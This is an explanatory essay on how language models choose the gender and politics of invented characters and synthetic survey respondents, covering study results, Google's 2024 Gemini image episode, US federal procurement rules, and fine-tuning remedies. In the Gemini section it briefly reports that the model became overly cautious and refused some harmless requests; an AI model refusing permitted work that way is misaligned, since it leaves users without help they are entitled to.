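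| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 75.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 44.8% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 64.5% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 90.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 10.4% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 1.9% | 65.4% |

(The paper's text gives the two Llama figures for conservatives in the opposite order. The ones here come from its tables.)

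The share of women among the characters shows no sign of a family effect. The two GPT models differ by 65 points, while GPT-3.5 is within 3 points of Claude and GPT-4o is within 4 points of the larger Llama. Chance can't explain the 65-point gap, since the share typically varied by only one to three points between repeated runs.

The names each model uses most often may partly explain these differences. The form asks for a name first, and a name like Emily largely determines the gender field that follows. In the published examples, which all come from one questionnaire, GPT-3.5 used the name Emily, Claude used Sarah and the small Llama used John. GPT-4o used Alex for three personas, who are a woman, a man and a non-binary person. One questionnaire is weak evidence, but if GPT-4o often uses Alex, that would help explain why its personas are so mixed.

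Newer models also favour particular names. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* reports that, when asked for a story with no further instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Elias, GPT-5.4-Mini favoured Mara and Olmo favoured Elara. "Mara" made up about 1 percent of all the words GPT-5.4-Mini wrote, but Gemini hardly used it. A large difference in the gender of two models' characters could therefore be due to one or two names. The paper also reports that large and small models of the same family write alike, which would be a family effect, but it gives no figures for this.

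### Llama's conservatives

The personas' politics do seem to depend on the model family. Conservatives make up under 1 percent of the personas from the GPT and Claude models, and a third or more of those from the Llama models. The share of conservatives differs by at least 32 points between the Llama models and the other two families, but by no more than about 10 points within any family.

Five models is a very small sample. If family made no difference, the two Llama models would have the two highest shares by chance one time in ten.

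The difference also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet little more than a first name, both called nearly everyone liberal. So Llama doesn't always write more conservatives. It may just be more likely to use the label when the prompt suggests it, as it did when characters were described as Baby Boomers.

In *The Personality Trap*, the Llama models generated mostly Christian characters from the questionnaires (61 and 76 percent), while no other model exceeded 13 percent. The questionnaire answers arguably do suggest Christians, since nearly all of the imaginary respondents denied ever having cheated, stolen or blamed somebody else, and few wanted to break rules.

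Some of the gap between Claude and Llama may come from how the models label their characters. Claude's Sarah is an accountant in Minneapolis who believes in marriage as an institution. Her biography calls her views on family life "generally conservative", but Claude labels her political orientation as centre. If Claude often writes mild conservatives and labels them centrists, the table overstates its difference from Llama. Coding the biographies with the political field hidden would show how often this happens.

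### Personas with extreme answers

The researchers also changed the questionnaires. In one condition, they set every answer on the Psychoticism scale to its extreme and left the other answers unchanged. Each model then wrote five new sets of personas.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | Conservative | Progressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.7% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 38.7% |
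| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 6.3% | 88.8% | 0% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% | 2.5% | 96.7% | 0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.7% |

The characters' politics shifted in the same direction in every model, and Llama stopped writing conservatives. The changes in gender differed by model. GPT-4o and Claude switched to non-binary characters, the larger Llama wrote even more men than before, and GPT-3.5 continued to write women.

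Psychologists associate Psychoticism with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The researchers know of no evidence linking the trait to being non-binary, and they worry that the models treat non-binary people as disordered.

The worry is reasonable, but the questions suggest a milder reading. The models saw the answers, not the name of the trait. A person with the top score would take drugs with strange effects, goes their own way, thinks marriage should be abolished, doesn't value society's rules, and doesn't worry about debt or mistakes at work. These answers describe a bohemian at least as well as a dangerous person. One questionnaire that had produced Alex Morgan, a centrist woman who writes for a living in Boston, now produced Alex Carter, a non-binary progressive artist in Portland who finds marriage outdated. GPT-4o and Claude seem to associate being non-binary with unconventional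 living, which is still a stereotype but is different from associating it with aggression. The shift to the left is even easier to explain, because wanting to abolish marriage is close to a political opinion.

### Why the shares don't reveal the link

It is tempting to conclude from these tables that GPT-4o links being non-binary with being progressive, but separate shares can't establish an association.

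The percentages of personas who are non-binary and who are progressive set a minimum for how many are both. If *a* percent of a group have one attribute and *b* percent have another, at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent have both. With extreme Psychoticism, that is at least 86 percent of GPT-4o's personas and 72 percent of Claude's. But these percentages don't determine whether the two attributes are associated. Out of 1,000 GPT-4o personas, 888 are non-binary and 977 are progressive, so 23 are not progressive. If all 23 are non-binary, then 97 percent of the non-binary personas are progressive, compared with 100 percent of the others, which is contrary to the stereotype. If none of the 23 are non-binary, the figures are 100 and 79 percent, a strong association in line with the stereotype.

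With the original questionnaires, the gender and political groups are small enough that they need not overlap. GPT-4o made 29 percent of its personas non-binary and 35 percent progressive, and these could be entirely different personas. Llama 3.1 70B made 22 percent of its personas women and 43 percent conservative, so all or none of the women could be conservative.

Pooling the ordinary and extreme personas would exaggerate the association between being non-binary and being progressive, just as pooling nurses with mechanics would. With equal numbers of GPT-4o's ordinary and extreme personas, the odds ratio would be about 6 even if the two traits were unrelated within each condition. Each persona's record contains both gender and politics, so tabulating one against the other separately for each condition would show whether they are related.

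### Newer models lean in opposite directions

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) repeated Fulgu and Capraro's test on ten newer models between May and July 2026. In this test, a model imagines the writer of a child's misspelled sentence. The table converts the scores into the share of imagined writers who were girls, counting each non-binary writer as half.

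| Model | Girls, feminine sentences | Girls, masculine sentences | Girls overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 4 | 84% | 39% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 28% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 20% | 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93% | 9% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 9% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 12% | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 84% | 14% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 69% | 4% | 36% |
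| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 1% | 35% |

Mistral and Gemini differ by far more than the choice of sentences could explain. However, Bolzoni and Capraro accessed Mistral directly and the other nine models through their public websites or apps, so hidden system prompts may account for some of the difference between Mistral and the rest. Of the two Claude models, only Sonnet shows a statistically significant lean towards girls, but the difference between the two is not significant when they are compared directly.

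The clearest change is among OpenAI's models. Applying the same conversion to the original results gives 74 percent girls for GPT-3.5, 63 percent for GPT-4 and 61 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 50 percent for GPT-5.5. A finding about "GPT" from 2024 would be wrong about GPT-5.5.

The Gemini and Qwen families do not favour male characters in every task. Zheng and colleagues tested closely related versions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max, and both made most of their American chief executives women. The versions differ slightly, but the task probably matters more, since a model can favour boys when generating children and women when generating executives.

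Zheng and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much current models vary when the prompt doesn't ask for gender. For each role and country, they measured how far the mix of women and men was from the population's, on a scale where a cast of only one gender scores about 0.31. The six models' averages ranged from 0.116 to 0.291. A cast that is 87 percent one gender would score about the same as the lowest average, so even the most balanced model was far from an even split within a typical role. The least balanced model made almost all the characters in a typical role the same gender.

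Associations also vary within model families. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured how strongly models from OpenAI and Mistral associated invented people's names, genders, ethnicities and sexual orientations with their class, education, occupation and interests. GPT-4o was in the group with the weakest associations, GPT-4.1 was in the middle group, and GPT-5 was in the group with the strongest. Mistral's models were also spread over all three groups. The smallest GPT-5 model had associations about as weak as GPT-4o's, so the newest generation isn't uniformly worse. Politics was not among the attributes, but the results give reason not to assume that a newer version has weaker stereotypes.

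### Models from different countries

A family's country of origin could also affect the politics of its characters. The best evidence on this concerns real people.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its description was. The researchers tagged the figures with the causes they stood for and compared the average ratings.

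Western models were relatively favourable to figures tagged with human rights, equality and minority groups, and models from Arabic-speaking countries were less so. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more highly than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. That comparison varies both the model's country of origin and the prompt language, but the researchers found that each affects the ratings on its own.

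Models from the same country also differed widely. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok the least. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok, and Meta's Llama models were closer to Gemini. In *The Personality Trap*, however, the Llama models wrote nearly all the conservative characters. Both findings can be right, because the two studies used different Llama models and very different tasks, but a model's treatment of real politicians evidently does not reliably predict the politics of the characters it invents.

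The study has other limits as evidence of family effects. It tested only one model from most companies, so the gap between Gemini and Grok could be specific to those two versions. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the gap could come from the grading. The data don't fully support the study's title, because the researchers measured the models' leanings, not their creators'. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects may be "relatively small when considered in isolation".

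A model describing Edward Snowden chooses only the tone, because his record is fixed, but a model inventing a whistleblower also chooses the character's gender and motive, and whether the character turns out to be right. A model that writes warmly about real activists may well make its fictional ones likeable, but no one seems to have checked. Researchers could ask a Chinese and an American model, in both Chinese and English, for a story about an activist who clashes with an official, and record whether the reader is meant to side with the activist or the official.

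### Evidence on the models of 2026

The evidence on gender is now reasonably current. The studies by Bolzoni and Capraro and by Zheng and colleagues together cover GPT-5.5 and 5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and 3.7, Llama 4, Mistral Small 4 and Kimi K3. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of repeated names, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. Running a name classifier over its 57,878 proper names would add gender shares for models including Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, allowing a direct comparison of those two versions.

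There is much less evidence on politics. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared synthetic respondents from GPT-5-mini and a Gemini model with real people. Some differences from the human answers appeared in only one model, but both models produced respondents who were less authoritarian, more protective of the environment and more engaged in politics than the real people.

In their interest in politics, Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's synthetic respondents resemble each other far more than either group resembles the public. Among real respondents, 33 percent were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80 percent of Gemini's respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's. One in five real respondents was not interested at all, compared with about one in a thousand synthetic respondents.

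*PoliticsBench* (2026) found a similar pattern, though it tested eight models in political role-play rather than the characters they invent. On a scale up to 20, liberal traits averaged 16.4 and conservative traits 9.3. The models scored similarly on every trait except moral certainty, on which Grok scored 17.9 and Claude 10.0. If these results carried over to fiction, Grok's characters might hold much the same opinions as Claude's but argue for them with more certainty.

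The evidence on the link between gender and politics comes mostly from even older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, though it also includes GPT-5-mini's answers as film characters. Löhr and colleagues found a contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, but it is based on one version of each.

No published study appears to measure the gender or politics of characters generated by GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, and none seems to measure the politics of those generated by Claude 5, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.7 or Kimi K3. An easy first step would be to give the 826 questionnaires to two versions from each of these families and cross-tabulate gender and politics in the results. This would test whether model family affects each attribute and the link between them.

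## What distribution a model should produce, and ways to change it

A model that makes 80 percent of its lawyers women doesn't match the American workforce. Whether that is a problem depends on the use. The mismatch would ruin a simulated survey of lawyers, but it might not matter in a collection of short stories. Researchers, developers and writers have favoured four rules for choosing the mix: matching the population, giving each group an equal share, leaving the attribute out, or varying it so that no role always goes to the same group.

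### Four answers

Matching the population appeals most to people who build synthetic respondents. Li and colleagues want developers to calibrate personas to the combinations of attributes in the target population, because the personas are supposed to represent it. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for tasks that need accurate statistics, such as medical diagnosis. They also raise the main objection, which is that the real distribution of jobs is partly a product of inequality, and a model that copies it can reinforce that inequality.

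One argument for equal shares is that an invented surgeon has no real gender for a model to get wrong. Jiang and colleagues use an even split as one of their two training targets because they think a model shouldn't favour either gender when it writes about a job. Finkley and colleagues want a looser target, with a more equal spread across masculine, feminine, non-binary and trans characters, and some characters left ambiguous.

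Equal shares are a problematic target because they depend on how many groups are listed. If the list has two genders, each gets half the surgeons, but adding non-binary people as a third group makes a third of surgeons non-binary, far above their share of the general population. Political labels are even more arbitrary. If a form lists "liberal", "very liberal" and "conservative", equal shares make two thirds of the characters liberal.

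A model can leave an attribute out, as most writers already do with politics. If it never mentions a nurse's party, it can't give her a stereotyped one. For gender, Finkley and colleagues note that some authors choose animal characters in the hope of creating "universal" characters who transcend gender. They object that neutrality can reduce the number of female characters while the male default remains.

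In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, defends something close to the fourth rule, writing that someone who asks for a picture of football players, or of a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people. Shieh and colleagues object more to the roles characters get in stories than to how many characters from each group appear. In their 2023 collection, Claude made a character named Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once, and writing more Juans in the same proportions would not fix that.

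The fourth rule is easy to confuse with equal shares, but a model can satisfy one without the other. If women make up 30 percent each of a model's surgeons, nurses and patients, the model associates no role with either gender, although women are a minority in every role. A model can also produce equal numbers of women and men overall but still associate each role with one gender, for example by making all its nurses women and all its mechanics men. Only an even split within every role satisfies both rules.

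The rule's weakness is that some roles belong mostly or entirely to one group, and a text that hides this can be false. For gender and politics, the rule would require an odds ratio of 1, meaning no association between the two, although real women and men differ politically.

### The same four characters under each rule

| Character | Match the population | Equal shares | Leave it out | Same mix in every role |
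| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent in an election poll | Necessary | Predicts a tie | Leaves nothing to check against the electorate | Erases real differences between voters |
| Surgeon in a short story | Acceptable, but copies the workforce | Works | Awkward in a long story | Works |
| Talking bear | Unclear which population | Works | Ordinary English | Works |
| United States senator in 1850 | Always a man | Wrong half the time | Possible, but readers will assume a man | Wrong whenever it produces a woman |

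The poll is the easiest case. If half of the synthetic respondents in each state are Democrats and half are Republicans, the poll predicts a tie in every state and is useless. Removing the link between gender and politics causes a less obvious error. Young American women are more often liberal than young men, so a model that gave both groups the average share of liberals would be about right for young people as a whole, but would show too few liberals among the women and too many among the men.

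Accuracy hardly constrains the surgeon's gender, because one story contains one surgeon and either gender is plausible. The mix only becomes visible over many stories, so the choice depends on what a regular reader should encounter. Equal numbers of male and female surgeons, or the same gender mix in every role, both seem fine here, provided that somebody also checks the mix among the patients. The surgeon's politics can be left out unless the plot needs them.

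Workforce statistics can't serve as a baseline for a bear character. About half of all bears are probably female, but a baseline drawn from popular children's books would be mostly male, so "match the population" could mean either. No one has measured any harm from calling one bear "it", but a model that calls half its bears "it" and nearly all the rest "he" is harder to defend, because nothing about bears or stories requires that pattern.

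A character who is a US senator in 1850 should be a man, because every senator then was. Modern party labels may also not fit him. The Republican Party didn't exist until 1854, so a form that offers only Democrat and Republican has no correct entry for a Whig.

These verdicts depend on the purpose of the text. The surgeons in a simulation of hospital staffing should match the real workforce. A woman can sit in the Senate of 1850 if the user asked for an alternate history. A comic fantasy about a bear who runs for mayor may need to give the bear a political party. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that the target must depend on the application. It's hard to see how any of the four rules could work as a default for everything a general-purpose model writes.

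### Gemini's images of people

The senator case occurred publicly in February 2024, soon after Google gave its chatbot, Gemini, the ability to produce pictures of people. Quartz reported that users got pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, a female pope and a Black pope. According to a report from *The Verge*, partly reproduced on downes.ca, a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" returned several people who appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first female senator was a white woman who served in 1922.

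Google paused all images of people, and Raghavan published an explanation the next day. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He also wrote that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google's cofounder Sergey Brin later blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to Fortune (2024).

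The prompt for the senator didn't specify a gender or race, so the product supplied them. These pictures came from an image model, Imagen 2, but a language model makes the same kind of choice when it invents a character.

Raghavan's post also gives a rule for when variety is appropriate. A user who asks for a dog walker may want a range of people, but a user who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the request describes. The rule is sensible but difficult to apply. "A US senator from the 1800s" contains no word for gender, and neither does "someone walking a dog". A system has to take history into account to infer that the senator must be a man. If the tuning reacted simply to missing gender and race words, it would have treated both prompts alike. This is a guess, because Raghavan doesn't describe how the tuning worked.

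Images of people returned about six months later. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced a newer image model, Imagen 3, with early access for paying users in English. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of minors.

The episode is good evidence against adding variety without exceptions. It says little about the dog walker, where a range of people misrepresents nothing.

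### The federal order on "woke AI"

The Gemini pictures later became an argument for federal policy. *Executive Order 14319*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, says that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, but doesn't name Gemini. It attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Google described an adjustment that went too far. In both accounts, developers caused the problem by a deliberate step. The evidence about the Founding Fathers is mixed, because *The Verge* got almost exclusively white men when it asked for pictures of them. Google may already have changed something by then, or the wording of the request may have mattered.

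The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when a user wants factual information or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Neither condition fits invented characters well. The first doesn't apply to the bear in a bedtime story, because a request for a story doesn't seek factual information, though it would apply to a factual question about senators in 1850. The second depends on intent. If post-training made a model's heroines progressive as a side effect, which is quite possible, nobody intentionally encoded that judgment on a literal reading. The order lists the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, so an agency could object to a developer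 who deliberately trained for equal shares, but it could hardly use the same words to object to a majority of female lawyers that nobody intended.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out presidential policy. His memo of December 11, 2025 told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by March 11, 2026. Agencies must at least ask a vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. A vendor could supply all four without measuring what kinds of characters its model generates. Agencies may also ask for more, including the results of bias tests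 that use pairs of prompts on political topics. For image tools, agencies should follow the guidance where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

By late 2026, government buyers were applying the order differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, as has the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. But the government kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and other things, and to suspend a model at any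 time.

That phrase comes closer to describing political content that a model adds unprompted than anything in the original order. If a prompt for a story didn't mention politics and the model wrote about a nurse who joins a climate march, the march might count as unsolicited ideological content, or it might just be one of the character's personal interests.

The Pentagon kept the original language. In an October 20 memo, it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Military branches and agencies can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The order therefore remains in force, although Vought's memo will lapse in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

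### Measured and inferred harm

The best evidence of harm is in research that uses synthetic respondents, because anyone can compare the results with real elections and surveys. Some of the simulations described earlier were badly wrong, and a researcher who published their results as findings about voters would have misled readers.

None of these studies measured the consequences of decisions based on these errors. Li and colleagues warn that a car company could misjudge demand because its synthetic customers prefer electric cars. This is possible but hypothetical, and a company would presumably check sales figures too.

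The evidence that stereotypes in generated fiction harm readers is indirect. Shieh and colleagues measured stereotypes in generated texts and cited earlier research in which similar stereotypes damaged people's wellbeing and self-image. The inference that these stories harm their readers may well be right, but the study didn't test their effect on readers. Finkley and colleagues didn't either, and they leave that question to future work.

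Both steps matter because a reader's exposure could differ greatly from what the earlier research examined. In the bedtime stories for sons and daughters, for instance, the difference within any one story was tiny.

The claims on the other side have the same weakness. The executive order calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and supports this with three anecdotes. Brin acknowledged that the Gemini pictures upset many people, but he did not quantify this effect on users. The benefits of a balanced cast are also inferred. We would learn more from an experiment with children than from generating more stories. The experiment could randomly assign children to a month of stories with different casts, then ask them who can be a surgeon.

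### Choosing the attributes before the model writes

The simplest remedy is to have a program, rather than the model, pick the character's attributes at random, in the desired proportions, and state them in the prompt. The census-based personas of Li and colleagues work this way. A story app could likewise flip a coin to decide whether to ask the model for a bear who is "she" or "he".

When Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak specified a worker's gender, Olmo 3 usually wrote a character of that gender. Choosing which gender to specify by coin flip would produce an even split among the characters with a gender, if the exceptions are equally common for both genders.

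The method needs data on how attributes occur together, and such data are scarce. Li and colleagues could draw age, sex, race and state jointly from the census. But most public tables give one attribute at a time, and sampling each attribute separately can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. Models can filter out such absurd combinations, but filtering doesn't restore the right proportions among the plausible ones.

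The census doesn't record political views, so those must come from another source. A program could choose a gender first, then draw an ideology from survey results for people of that gender and age. The stated attributes would then reflect the real link between gender and politics, but this wouldn't control how the model interprets them. Yu, Ye and colleagues built their profiles without a language model, and GPT-4o still produced far too many Democratic votes from them.

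### Asking the model to balance its output

Instructing the model is even easier, but it worked poorly in experiments by Jiang and colleagues. They asked four small Qwen and Llama models about 39 British and American occupations. In one task, the model gave a gender for a person in the occupation. In the other, it wrote a story about a day in that person's life, and a larger model classified the person's gender.

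They ran each occupation 100 times and compared the result with a target, either an even split or the real workforce. With two genders, their measure, the mean absolute error, is the distance in percentage points between the share of women and the target, averaged over occupations. The figures below average the published results over the four models and two countries.

| Method | Direct answer, even target | Story, even target | Direct answer, real workforce | Story, real workforce |
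| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged model | 31 | 34 | 19 | 24 |
| Percentages in the prompt | 30 | 32 | 23 | 28 |
| Prompt to follow real-world statistics | – | – | 27 | 39 |
| SFT | 7 | 34 | 16 | 25 |
| DPO | 50 | 33 | 18 | 25 |
| New fine-tuning method | 7 | 34 | 10 | 26 |

Putting the percentages in the prompt barely brought the output closer to the even target and made it match the workforce less closely. The vague instruction to follow real-world statistics raised the error most, from 24 to 39 points in stories.

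A model told to make 21 percent of its software developers women will probably miss that target, because it writes each of the 100 stories in a separate conversation and has no record of the others. To meet the target, it would have to choose each developer's gender at random, with a 21 percent chance of a woman. If it always picks the more likely gender instead, every developer will be a man. Li and colleagues similarly found that several prompts encouraging political neutrality made no substantial difference.

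Jiang and colleagues tested four small models that are well behind those of late 2026. They didn't test a reasoning model, which could in principle simulate the die roll before it starts the story.

### Fine-tuning towards a target

Their own method, published in April 2026, trains the die roll into the model. It adds a marker token for each gender, and the model must produce one before it writes anything else. Training has two goals.

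One is to give the markers the right probabilities. The training penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target:

KL = Σ target(*g*) × log(target(*g*) / model(*g*))

The sum is over the genders *g*. With an even target and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.51 for a model that gives the male marker a probability of 90 percent, 0.02 at 60 percent, and zero at 50 percent. Ordinary preference training has no such term, so nothing in it keeps the model producing a mixture of genders.

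The other goal is to make the text agree with its marker. For this, Jiang and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which raises the probability of responses labeled desirable and lowers that of responses labeled undesirable, without comparing them in pairs. Given a prompt, the finished model draws a marker at random according to the trained probabilities, then generates the text that follows it.

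This worked well for direct answers, cutting the average error against an even target from 31 points to 7. A fair coin flipped 100 times per occupation would have an average error of about 4 points, so there was little left to improve. SFT on balanced examples did equally well on the even target, but the new method did better when the target was the real workforce, cutting the error to 10 points compared with 16 for SFT. Models trained on British occupations also did fairly well on American ones, and their scores on tests of general ability changed little.

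DPO failed completely on the even target, where its error of 50 points means that each occupation had only one gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that DPO pushes a model towards a single best response. That makes sense for a workforce target, where, for example, most of the pairs for software developers favour the man. It makes less sense for the even target, where half of the pairs favour each gender and should cancel out.

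None of this carried over to stories. With the even target, the new method's error was 34 points, the same as the unchanged model's, so the average occupation was still split about 84 to 16. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's existing associations between jobs and genders regain their influence in longer text. If the markers had the right probabilities, the model must often have drawn "female" and then written a man. They showed that the marker and the text agreed closely for direct answers, and the same check on the stories would show where the method failed. The method did shift the mood of the stories, cutting the error for positive, negative and neutral sentiment by more than a third.

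For fiction, then, assigning character traits by a coin flip outside the model currently looks better than fine-tuning. The coin flip also works with commercial models, whose weights users can't retrain.

Neither remedy changes what the model writes about a woman once she is a character. Finkley and colleagues cite research by Mickel and co-authors, who found that models with more women in their output still described women and men differently. Choosing gender by coin flip can make half the surgeons women while their stories still focus on warmth and appearance. Similarly, Juan can appear as often as anyone else and still be the one who needs tutoring. Controlling a character's role requires selecting the role at random as well as the gender, and controlling the description requires checking the finished text.

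The link between gender and politics poses a similar problem. Separate targets for gender and politics would not control how often each combination appears, so a developer would need a marker and a target for every combination, such as "conservative woman". Jiang and colleagues trained for gender, race and sentiment one at a time and left combinations to later work.
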